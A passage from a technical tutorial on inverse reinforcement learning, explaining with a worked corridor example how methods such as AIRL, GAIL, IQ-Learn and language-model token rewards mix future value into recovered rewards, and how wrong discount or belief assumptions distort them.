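Here π(a|s) is the learner's probability of taking the action, which is known, and f is the learned function. The form comes from comparing whole trajectories. Under the model's assumptions, the probability of a trajectory from the demonstrator is proportional to the exponential of its total f, multiplied by its transition probabilities. The probability of the same trajectory from the learner is the product of the learner's action probabilities and the same transition probabilities. Dividing the first by the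 second cancels the transition probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is the sum of f − log π over the steps, plus a constant. AIRL uses the term for a single step as the discriminator's log-odds. Kang points out that this is a convenient substitute for the exact single-step classifier, which would have to account for all the histories that could lead to that step.

What f converges to follows in three steps. When the learner has matched the demonstrator, D is 0.5, as in GAIL. The formula gives 0.5 only if exp(f(s,a)) equals π(a|s), which is now the demonstrator's own probability. Taking logarithms gives

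f(s,a) = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a)

The unrestricted version of AIRL returns the soft advantage. Kang remarks that it isn't new information, because anyone who counts the demonstrator's choices can compute log π directly. The result holds only if training has fully converged and the network is flexible enough to represent the soft advantage.

Fu and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, in which only actions taken in one state gave a reward. The unrestricted version returned a shaped advantage, while a version restricted to state-only rewards recovered the true reward. To check a function of unknown origin, one can add up exp(f(s,a)) over the actions in each state. If the sum is 1 in every state, the function is log π. With AIRL it also matters which quantity one saves, because the learner trains on the log-odds, f − log π, which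 are zero everywhere once training has converged.

*IQ-Learn* (2021), short for inverse soft-Q learning, does not use a discriminator. Every Q-function determines one policy, through the soft-optimal formula, and one reward, so *IQ-Learn* searches over Q-functions instead of rewards and policies. The trained network is a Q-function, and anyone who uses its output as a reward will get the agent in the doorway. The algorithm computes the reward in a separate step.

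The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action without using rewards. The network produces a number called a logit for each action, and the action probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. A soft-optimal demonstrator's probabilities follow the same formula, with Q-values in place of logits. But adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine that number. A cloned policy's logits are therefore Q-values plus an unknown offset for each state.

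For the soft-optimal demonstrator with a reward of 50 at the goal, the methods would return these numbers at D. The last column shows what a fully optimal agent would choose if it treated these numbers as rewards.

| Method | What it learns | Enter G | Wait at D | Agent's choice at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | | 50 | 0 | enter |
| Feature matching, one weight per state and action | a shaped reward | 1.7 | −4.8 | enter |
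| GAIL | a constant | 0.69 | 0.69 | wait forever |
| AIRL, unrestricted | the soft advantage | −0.007 | −5.001 | enter |
| Inverse soft-Q learning, if it finds the true Q | the soft Q-value | 50 | 45.006 | wait forever |
| Logits of a cloned policy | soft Q-value plus offset c | 50 + c | 45.006 + c | enter if c is below about −44.5 |

### Converting Q-values into a reward

A Q-value is the reward for a step plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting the second part recovers the first:

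r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, V is the soft value. With the corridor's original numbers, waiting at D gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 and entering G gives 1 − 0 = 1. Fetching the key gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so it is no longer rewarded.

Converting a Q-value to a reward requires the discount factor, the Q-values of all actions in the next state, and an average over possible next states. Computing that average requires either the dynamics or sampled transitions. *IQ-Learn* subtracts γV(s') for the one next state that occurred. This equals the average when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, a single sample can give a strange result.

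Suppose fetching the key succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent at A. Retrying until it works now has a value of 0.736 at A, slightly more than the 0.729 for walking round, so the Q-value of fetching is 0.736. After a success, the formula gives 0.736 − 0.9 × 0.9 = −0.074. After a failure, it gives 0.736 − 0.9 × 0.736 = 0.074. The average is zero, which is correct, but someone looking at single steps would conclude that the agent dislikes getting the key and enjoys failing.

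Averaging over many attempts from the same state solves this problem. When states are continuous, hardly any state occurs twice, so the observer has to fit a function instead. Kang warns against choosing the Q-function that minimises the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r(s,a) + γV(s'), where s' is the one recorded next state. On average, this squared difference is too large by γ² times the variance of V(s'). The excess doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and it biases the fit towards Q-functions whose values vary little between the possible next states. Two independent next states for the same state and action would remove the bias, but recorded data contain only one.

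The reward that comes out also depends on the offsets in the Q-values that went in. Since Q(s,a) equals log π(a|s) + V(s), the conversion can be written as

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

This is the formula for all rewards that fit a soft-optimal demonstrator, with V in place of the freely chosen function v. The result is the true reward only if V is the true value function. At D, logits of 50 and 45.006 convert to rewards of 50 for entering and 0 for waiting. Logits of 25 and 20.006 give the same choice probabilities but convert to a shaped reward of 25 for entering and −2.5 for waiting.

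### Token rewards read from language models

Language models are cloned policies on a very large scale. They write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. Researchers usually set γ to 1. In pre-training, and later in fine-tuning on example answers, the model learns to predict the next token in existing text. It produces a logit for every possible token.

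In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed that any language model's logits are the soft Q-function of some token reward. They proved that each reward here corresponds to exactly one Q-function, and vice versa. But adding the same offset to every logit at a given step leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so those probabilities are compatible with many Q-functions and as many rewards. Rafailov and colleagues warn that the reward for a given set of logits may not be smooth or well-behaved. They focused mainly on models trained on human comparisons of answers, whose token scores are advantages.

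In June 2025, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, applied the conversion to ordinary language models and called the result the endogenous reward:

reward of a token = α log π(token | text so far) + V(text so far) − V(text including the token)

Here α is the weight of the entropy bonus. They report that this reward outperformed the common practice of asking a language model to judge answers, and that it could also beat reward models trained on human preferences. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey from February 2026, describes the method as a form of reward shaping and notes that the derivation assumes near-optimal demonstrations.

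Summing the endogenous reward over a complete answer cancels the intermediate values, leaving α times the log-probability of the answer plus the value of the prompt. When you compare two answers to the same prompt, the value of the prompt also cancels, so the comparison depends only on probabilities that training determines. Li, Xu and colleagues state that nobody could recover the true reward even with full knowledge of the demonstrator's policy, so their guarantee covers only such comparisons. It limits the error in predicted preferences to αH/2 times the largest error in the model's log-probabilities, where H is the length of the answer, so the limit is looser for longer answers.

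That guarantee doesn't cover how the reward is divided among the tokens. Suppose someone adds 3 to every logit the model produces directly after one specific opening sentence. The model still writes the same text, but the extracted reward for the token that completes the sentence falls by 3, and the reward for every token that could come next rises by 3. Training therefore can't determine whether the writers valued the opening sentence itself or what it led to. Comparisons between answers to different prompts have the same weakness, and so do scores for unfinished answers, because the value of the last state remains in their sum.

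*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) arrives at token rewards by proving that fine-tuning on example answers is a special case of *IQ-Learn*, with γ equal to 1 and no extra penalty on the reward. In that case the objective adds up Q(s,a) − V(s') over each demonstration and subtracts the value of the prompt. Adding and subtracting V(s) at each step turns the sum into the total of Q(s,a) − V(s), which is log π, plus the value of the prompt minus the value of the finished answer. The value of the prompt cancels and a finished answer has a value of zero. This leaves only the log-probability of the demonstrations, which is what fine-tuning maximises.

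Li, Vu and colleagues then used log π as the token reward, relying on the shaping theorem to justify leaving the value terms in. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a longer answer usually has a lower total, and a model trained on this reward learns to stop early. To counter this, they subtracted the log-probability that a half-trained copy of the same model gave each token. The reward then measures how much more likely the token became in the second half of fine-tuning.

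They fine-tuned four models on 100,000 example answers and trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of the models before the extra training. Besides the full method, Li, Vu and colleagues tested a version that converts log π to r, and another that uses log π without the half-trained copy. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the new answers won this percentage of comparisons, with ties counting as half:

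| Model | Full method | Converted to r | Log π alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 61.0 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

Removing the future value made the results worse for all four models, and did so on three other benchmarks too. The converted reward is not necessarily a less accurate account of what the writers wanted, because for a complete answer r and log π differ only by the value of the prompt, so a perfect optimiser would reach the same policy with either. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the estimates of V, which shifts the totals by different amounts at different positions. Leaving future value in the reward made training easier, as it does when engineers use shaping deliberately.

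The discount experiment fits this explanation, because the value terms in log π cancel only if training uses the same γ as the extraction, which used γ = 1. Li, Vu and colleagues got the highest win rates when they trained with no discount, and lower win rates at every discount factor they tried, down to 0.93. They also suggest that discounting gives early tokens too much weight.

In one of the paper's examples, a worker earns 10 dollars an hour for the first 40 hours of a week and 1.2 times as much for overtime, and the question asks for the pay for 45 hours. In an answer that wrongly multiplies by 2.2, the mistaken digit gets a low token score. In the correct answer, the "5" for the overtime hours gets a high score, although the question never mentions that number and the answer skips the subtraction that produces it. If the asker wants only the final figure, the 5 is a means to it, and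 its high score is leaked instrumental value. That score is useful for teaching a model arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the writers cared about the number of overtime hours.

*Beyond Imitation* also contains a theorem that limits the error in the reward to a constant times the error in the policy. The proof assumes a penalty on the reward strict enough to single out one reward from those that fit. The equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no such penalty, so the theorem does not show that fine-tuning recovers the writers' reward.

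Even if you could perfectly separate present reward from future value, a more basic problem would remain. Under the soft-optimal model, a more probable choice is a better one, but in written text the most probable continuation is often just the most ordinary. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) studies training on open-ended writing with a fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as the reward, and finds what it calls a triviality bias. In any given context, the most likely token gets the highest reward. Converting log π to r would not remove this bias, because the most probable answer to a prompt also has the highest total under r. The paper's correction compares the fine-tuned model with a general model and adjusts the reward according to the token's probability.

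Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, describe a similar "mimetic bias" in reasoning tasks, where the reward measures how likely a step is rather than whether it is logically sound. Their method first extracts the endogenous reward, then adds shaping with a potential that includes V. The value terms from the two steps cancel, so the final reward is α log π plus a term for agreement with a consensus. The shaping thus restores the future value that the extraction removed. They report 8.5 to 14.2 percent better reasoning accuracy than standard endogenous rewards. But the consensus comes only from answers whose final result passed a check, and this outside information may account for the gain.

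Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, object to taking token scores from a model that also writes text, because a model can be confident and wrong. In their example, such a model gave high scores to line breaks and low scores to the numbers the calculation depended on. They trained a separate scoring model on pairs of better and worse answers and used its logits as token scores. Compared with a model that scores only the complete answer, this raised the average share of mathematics problems solved at the first attempt by 5.85 percentage points with the training algorithm PPO and by 4.70 with REINFORCE. Training also converged 12 times faster on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

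They call these scores token rewards, but they also argue that the logits match the optimal Q-values up to an offset in each state. Their training algorithms update each token using only that token's score, without adding the scores of later tokens, which is the safe way to use Q-values. An algorithm that summed the scores over the rest of the answer would count the same future rewards repeatedly, and a model could then raise its total by prolonging promising steps and delaying the answer.

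## Set the planning horizon assumed for the demonstrator

Recordings of behaviour do not include the demonstrator's discount factor, so the observer has to assume one. If the observer assumes less foresight than the demonstrator has, some actions will seem to lead to too little reward to be worth taking, and the observer will have to add reward to explain them.

A discount of γ corresponds to a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is the discounted sum of a reward of 1 on every step. A discount of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps, and 0.99 gives about 100.

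### What a wrong discount adds to the reward

Let γ be the demonstrator's discount and γ̂ the discount the observer assumes. Q and V are the demonstrator's actual values, calculated with γ. Ignoring the entropy term, the observer recovers

r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ̂E[V(s')]

Since Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], the error is

r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) = (γ − γ̂)E[V(s')]

Each step's reward is wrong by the value of the state it leads to, multiplied by the error in the discount. In the corridor, where γ is 0.9, the observer would recover these rewards:

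| Action | γ̂ = 0 | γ̂ = 0.5 | γ̂ = 0.9 | γ̂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.045 |
| Open the door | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Enter the goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait at D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.05 |

At γ̂ = 0, the observer assumes that the demonstrator cares only about the present step, so it treats the whole Q-value as reward. At γ̂ = 0.95, it assumes too much foresight and assigns the key a negative reward. The reward for entering G is 1 in every column because nothing follows it.

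We can also write r̂ as a weighted mix of the true reward, with weight γ̂/γ, and the Q-value, with weight 1 − γ̂/γ. This is close to conflation as Marklund and colleagues define it, except that it uses Q in place of V. At γ̂ = 0.5, the weight on Q is about 0.44.

The rewards that fit at an assumed discount γ̂ are A(s,a) + v(s) − γ̂E[v(s')], with v free as before. The formula sets v equal to the demonstrator's true value function, which isolates the effect of the discount. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) proves the general form for a fully optimal demonstrator.

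If the observer knows the sizes of the advantages, no choice of v removes the error completely. At γ̂ = 0, v adds the same amount to every action in a state, so the recovered reward for fetching the key has to be 0.081 higher than for walking round, although the true reward for both is zero. At other discounts, a reward of zero for waiting at A and at K requires v(A) to be 0.9 times v(K), whereas a reward of zero for fetching requires it to be γ̂ times v(K). These requirements are compatible only if γ̂ is 0.9. A fully optimal demonstrator is consistent with more rewards, including a reward for G alone, which makes the key route best at every γ̂ above 0. A wrong discount then permits leakage but does not force it.

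An agent that plans with r̂ and γ̂ together behaves like the demonstrator, but one that plans with r̂ and the correct discount of 0.9 may not. With the rewards for γ̂ = 0.5, waiting at D forever is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 4 and entering G is worth 1, so the agent stays in the doorway. The same happens for any γ̂ below 0.8.

Keeping the recovered rewards together with their assumed γ̂ is safe only while the corridor stays the same. If someone welds the door shut and the agent uses the stored rewards for γ̂ = 0.5, fetching the key and pushing at the door forever is worth 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.76. Walking round is worth only 0.729, so the agent fetches the key and pushes at the door.

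### How much damage a small error can do

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, any error in the assumed discount, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the recovered reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

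The proof uses shaping that cancels at one discount but not at another. Suppose the observer assumes a discount of 0.89, while the demonstrator is fully optimal with a discount of 0.9. The observer can give K a potential of 10, which adds 8.9 for fetching the key and subtracts 10 for opening the door. At 0.89 the two cancel, so the reward still fits the demonstrations. At 0.9 they sum to 8.9 − 0.9 × 10 = −0.1. This loss is larger than the key route's advantage of 0.081 over walking round, so an agent using this reward with the correct discount would walk round.

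This is a worst case, because a potential of 10 is ten times the reward for reaching the goal, and a method that favours small rewards would not return it. If v is the true value function, an error of 0.01 in the discount changes each reward in the corridor by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid the problem, although the restricted set would have to contain the true reward. They also point out that misjudging how noisy the demonstrator's choices are does no comparable harm, because the recovered reward still ranks policies correctly. An observer with limited time should therefore use it to get the discount right.

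### People who change their minds as a reward gets closer

A single γ may be the wrong model. Experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. Someone who discounts this way can make a plan and later abandon it without having learned anything new.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the results 30. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person buys the membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. If going home is worth 0, an observer who assumes a constant discount can explain this only if buying has a reward of at least 0, and so concludes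 that the person doesn't mind paying for a membership they never use. The inferred reward for buying now includes the membership's instrumental value as a means to an end the person gave up.

Knowing the correct discount function is not enough to solve this. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data on such agents' behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under a different discount function. This holds in almost every environment with episodes of limited length, provided the two functions weigh the next step against the present one differently. The result matters for anyone who infers a reward from people and gives it to an agent that discounts at a constant rate.

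With the wrong discount model, inverse reinforcement learning can also miss one of the demonstrator's ends. In an essay on the method's pitfalls, Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it only on the last day. After six days of waiting, a model that assumes near-optimal behaviour gives a very high probability that finishing is worth less to the person than the effort, but a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives this a high probability.

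Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer the discounting together with the preferences. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers a preference for doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and gave in to temptation when the route passed the doughnut shop. This probability depends on the prior, and rises if the observer considers random mistakes less likely.

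### Recordings that stop before the goal

A recording that ends too early has a similar effect to a short assumed horizon. Suppose the camera in the corridor switches off when the agent reaches D, and the observer treats D as the end of the episode. The observer then takes the value of D to be zero and recovers a reward of 0.9 for opening the door and the correct reward of 0 for fetching the key. All the leaked value falls on the last recorded step, whereas a short γ̂ spreads it over every step that leads toward a later reward.

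The observer can avoid this error by treating D as a state with an unknown value. The recording then fits both a demonstrator who wanted to open the door and one who was on the way to something else, and the observer can tell which only from footage of what happened next or from some other knowledge.

Steinhardt and Evans expect this problem to be common because internet services mostly collect short snapshots of many people. If one person is fetching a key and another is walking through a door, they may have different aims or be at different stages of the same plan. Some services follow individuals for years, but they record only what happens online. The data would include a student's visits to course notes but might not include the exam and internship that followed.

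Even a complete recording may not be enough if the observer judges a reward by how well it predicts actions. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. The right explanation could reach 100 percent, but small errors in how it models the plan may lower its accuracy below 99 percent.

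The assumed discount factor can easily cause such an error. On the first day, a reward due on day 100 keeps about 37 percent of its value at a discount factor of 0.99 per day, and about 0.003 percent at 0.9. An observer who assumes 0.9 would have to make the goal about 12,500 times as large to give it the same weight on the first day, so a reward for the boring work itself fits much more easily.

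The details of the work might reveal the plan, since a person studying for an exam studies differently from one who enjoys it. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable, but note that language models that ignored grammatical structure had long predicted the next word better than models built on it. They suggest giving extra weight to predictions closely tied to the reward, which in their example would be predictions of what the person does on day 100.

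### Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs

People act on what they expect to happen, and the observer usually calculates with what does happen. If the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are wrong, the recovered reward is off by

γ × (the next state's average value under the demonstrator's beliefs − its average value under the true dynamics)

where both averages use the values the demonstrator has in mind.

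Suppose someone has welded the corridor's door shut and the demonstrator does not know. The demonstrator fetches the key and pushes at the door, assigning a Q-value of 0.9 to pushing. The observer knows that pushing leaves the agent at K, which the demonstrator values at 0.9, and so recovers a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.09 for pushing. For an agent trained on this reward, pushing forever is worth 0.9. From A, that plan is worth 0.81 and walking round is worth 0.729, so the agent fetches the key and never stops pushing, whereas the demonstrator would have given up once they realised the door was welded shut.

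Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this might conclude that they wanted a walk. Evans and colleagues treat the person's belief as another unknown. In one of their simulations, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop, and this single walk leaves several explanations open under their model. The person may want noodles and not know that the shop is closed, may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may be moving at random.

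Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption. In one case they describe, researchers could avoid it because professional tennis players serve to win the game. The researchers took that reward as known and inferred what the servers believed about the effect of each serve's direction. This isn't possible in most applications of inverse reinforcement learning, where the reward is the unknown. Comparisons of recorded behaviour also mix beliefs with rewards, because people judge the behaviour partly by what they expect to follow.

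A small mistake about the dynamics can matter as much as a small mistake about the discount. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right goes straight, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these outcomes has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal, so an observer cannot tell them apart from behaviour on the slippery grid. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours moving right and the second penalises it.

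### Why a shorter horizon can fit better

Assuming too short a horizon may nevertheless help. Xu and colleagues found that, with few demonstrations, a γ̂ below the true discount often led to policies closer to the demonstrator's. They explain this with a bound on the value lost by following the recovered policy, expressed as the sum of two terms. One comes from errors in the estimated reward, which grow with γ̂ and shrink as data accumulate. The other comes from planning with the wrong discount and falls to zero as γ̂ approaches the true value.

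The first term grows partly because a longer horizon makes more policies optimal under some reward, which gives the observer more ways to overfit. Xu and colleagues count a single possible policy at γ̂ = 0. That count holds only if, in each state, the same action has the highest immediate reward under every reward function considered. An observer who can choose r(s,a) freely can reproduce any policy at γ̂ = 0 by assigning a reward of 1 to each demonstrated action and 0 to the others. A short horizon therefore guards against overfitting only when something else limits which reward functions the observer can choose.

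The bound is also too loose to determine which γ̂ is best. With a true discount of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100 times the largest reward, and at γ̂ = 0.9 the second term alone is 90 times that reward.

The experiments give more direct evidence. Xu and colleagues tested a linear-programming method based on Ng and Russell's and a maximum-entropy method on four kinds of grid task with a true discount of 0.99. They counted the states where the recovered policy's action differed from the demonstrator's. In all four tasks and with every amount of data, the best γ̂ was below 0.99. It was high when data were very scarce, because planning ahead helped the methods predict the demonstrator's actions in states missing from the data. It fell with a moderate amount of data and rose again as the amount increased further.

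Their score measures imitation in an unchanged environment, not whether the reward was right. In the corridor, the rewards for γ̂ = 0.5 would get a perfect score even though they assign 0.36 to the key. With plentiful data, the linear-programming method made few errors even at very short horizons, where the reward for each step has to account for almost all of the choice. But with this better fit, more of what the demonstrator wanted as a means can end up in the reward.

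### Choosing and varying the assumed discount

If you only want to copy behaviour in the same environment, you can choose γ̂ by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues held out 20 percent of the demonstrations, fitted a reward to the rest at each of 20 values of γ̂ between 0 and the true discount, and kept the value that gave the fewest wrong actions on the held-out demonstrations. This worked almost as well as choosing γ̂ with knowledge of the demonstrator's action in every state. If the true discount is unknown, the search can run up to just below 1. You would then store the chosen γ̂ with the reward and use both when planning.

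Cross-validation can't determine which planning horizon to assume if you want to know what the demonstrator values or to use the reward somewhere else. In the corridor, r̂ reproduces the demonstrator's choices at every γ̂, so every γ̂ gives the same number of errors. You need evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as choices the same person made between known rewards at different delays. Published figures are a weak substitute because estimates of how much people discount vary widely. Rawat and Rust report that economists often assume a discount factor, but that Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 how certain restrictions on the reward can identify it. Demonstrators with different known horizons are another source of information.

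A discount factor depends on the length of a time step, so that length should be checked before borrowing a value from another study. A discount of 0.99 per minute is about 0.55 per hour, so using 0.99 with hourly data would assume a much longer planning horizon than the original study did.

Whichever value of γ̂ you choose, it is worth refitting the reward at several others across the range you consider plausible. By the formula, each step's reward falls linearly as γ̂ rises, at a rate equal to the value of what follows. In the corridor, the reward for the key falls from 0.81 at γ̂ = 0 to zero at 0.9, while the reward for entering G stays at 1. If a reward changes sign within the plausible range, you cannot tell from the data whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes that step.

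A demonstrator may value a step partly for itself even if the step's recovered reward falls. If the demonstrator also enjoyed picking up the key, and that enjoyment was worth 0.2, the recovered reward for picking it up would fall by the same 0.81, from 1.01 to 0.2. The comparison also requires a method that sets the free offsets the same way each time, as the formula does by using the true values. A method that returns advantages gives the same numbers at every γ̂, even though those numbers include future value.

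## Restrict the reward so that it cannot carry future value

Even an observer who knows the demonstrator's discount has to choose one number, v(s), for each state, and a bad choice puts future value into the reward. An assumption about the form of the reward can determine these numbers. The observer might assume that the demonstrator cares only about which state it is in, or that one action gives it no reward. These assumptions don't come from the demonstrations, and a wrong one can still fit the demonstrated behaviour perfectly.

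### Rewards that depend only on the state

Under a state-only reward, the agent gets the same reward at A whether it fetches the key, walks round or waits, because it is in the same state when it chooses. If it prefers fetching, it must prefer what comes afterwards, so the observer can no longer explain the choice by a reward for fetching itself.

The corridor's own reward needs a small adjustment to fit this form, because entering G and waiting at D have different rewards although the agent takes both actions at D. Suppose the agent stays at G and receives a reward of 0.111 on every step there. The value of being at G is then 0.111 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.11, or 1 when discounted back to D, so the values of the agent's actions before G do not change.

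Fu and colleagues gave the conditions under which the restriction works. Any two rewards that fit the same soft-optimal demonstrator differ by shaping. If both are state-only, then

r'(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s')] − f(s)

for some function f. The left side is the same for every action, so the right side must be too. When every action has a certain outcome, f must therefore have the same value at all the states that can follow s. From A the agent can reach A, K and W1, so f is equal at those three. From K it can reach K and D, so f(D) has that value as well. Continuing in this way, we find that f is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

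Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. They call dynamics that link all the states "decomposable". The corridor's dynamics are decomposable because the agent can wait. If it couldn't, the agent at K would have to go on to D. A reward of 0.9 at K and −1 at D would then fit as well as 0 at both, since 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The reward for holding the key would then be instrumental value, even though the reward function depends only on the state.

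"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" calls a reward disentangled if it yields the same best policy as the true reward under all dynamics. Its first theorem states that if the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that fits a soft-optimal demonstrator is disentangled. Its second theorem states that only state-only rewards have this property. The second theorem's proof uses an agent that moves from S to A or B and back again, with a reward of 1 at A and −1 at B. A reward of 1 for the action that leads to A and −1 for the action that leads to B produces the same behaviour. But if the two actions swap destinations, an agent with this action-based reward goes to B every time.

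This example rules out rewards that depend on the action. The second theorem's wording also covers rewards that depend on the next state, which is too broad, because the 1999 shaping theorem shows that a shaping term preserves the best policy under all dynamics if the agent recomputes it from the state it actually reaches.

The first theorem requires that the size of the advantages can be inferred from the demonstrator's choices. If the demonstrator is fully optimal, a state-only reward can still include a bonus for the key, here of up to 0.111 for every step at K or D.

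### How AIRL separates reward from value

The function f in unrestricted AIRL converges to the soft advantage. The state-only version builds f from two parts:

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

Here g is meant to be the reward and h a potential that absorbs the future value. After training, the observer keeps g and discards h.

In a deterministic environment with a state-only reward, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as f. If f has converged to the advantage, then by the linking argument h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c for some constant c. If g could also depend on the action, f could equal the advantage with any h, because g could be chosen to compensate.

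In 2017, Fu and colleagues tested the method by changing the transition probabilities of their random problems after learning the reward. The state-only reward still led to the best policy, while the state-action reward did little better than choosing at random. In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, where a wall forced it round one side during training and round the other side afterwards. Only the state-only AIRL reward consistently got it to the goal. The copied policy and the state-action rewards sent it along the now-blocked old path.

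The third test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. These are the mean scores over five runs:

| What guided the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| State-only reward from an earlier adversarial method | −43.4 |
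| Policy copied by GAIL from the healthy ant | −58.8 |

The AIRL reward got the ant moving but achieved only about 41 percent of the score achieved with the true reward. The earlier method performed poorly even on the original task, which shows that a state-only form doesn't help if training goes badly. The design of g may also have helped AIRL. In the maze and ant tests, g was a linear function, which left it little room to represent future value, while h was a neural network.

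The restriction also made AIRL worse at imitation on a running task called Half-Cheetah. When Fu and colleagues left the environment unchanged, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version scored 1,839.8, about the same as the demonstrator.

### Random outcomes need a stronger condition

Linked states are not enough when actions have random outcomes. Suppose an agent moves among three states, x, y and z. In each state it can choose a safe action, which leads to x, or a coin toss, which leads to y or z with equal probability. All three states are linked. But the agent is indifferent between the two actions whether the reward is 0 everywhere or 0 at x, 1 at y and −1 at z. An observer could tell these rewards apart only if a new action led to y for certain.

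Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected value at the next step. Anyone who knows the dynamics can check this by solving a set of linear equations. Linked states are sufficient when outcomes are certain, or when each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Cao and colleagues also point out that a problem with a single action can have all its states linked, even though watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward.

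This condition helps explain why the 2017 test on random problems succeeded. With four actions in each of 16 states, the condition imposes 48 equations on 16 unknowns, and when the probabilities are drawn at random, the only solutions are almost always constants.

AIRL also has difficulty with random outcomes. Its f depends on which next state happened to occur, but log π(a|s) does not, so f may be unable to match the advantage at all. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s') with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. This lets f take the right form, but in the coin-toss problem the observer would still be unable to choose between the two rewards.

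Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined why AIRL rewards had transferred poorly in other researchers' experiments. Many of those researchers had trained the learner with soft actor-critic, which adds an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues prove that the recovered reward then contains an extra term of −γ times the weight of the bonus times the expected entropy of the demonstrator's next choice. That entropy depends on the original dynamics, so the reward does too. They recommend learning the reward with PPO and using soft actor-critic only to train a new agent on it.

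Their proof assumes that the demonstrator receives no entropy bonus. A soft-optimal demonstrator does receive one, and the log-odds that an AIRL learner trains on, f − log π, already include a bonus of weight 1. The learner's total bonus needs to match the demonstrator's.

Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing decomposability with a condition on P, the matrix of transition probabilities averaged over the demonstrator's actions. The condition is that P minus the identity matrix has a rank equal to the number of states minus one. This doesn't solve the problem, because the coin-toss example also meets the condition. Only the comparison between actions reveals the reward, and averaging over actions removes that comparison.

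### When the actions themselves matter

People often care about what they do as well as where they are, because walking takes effort and driving uses fuel. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely satisfy AIRL's assumptions, because the reward people get from a choice usually depends on the choice itself.

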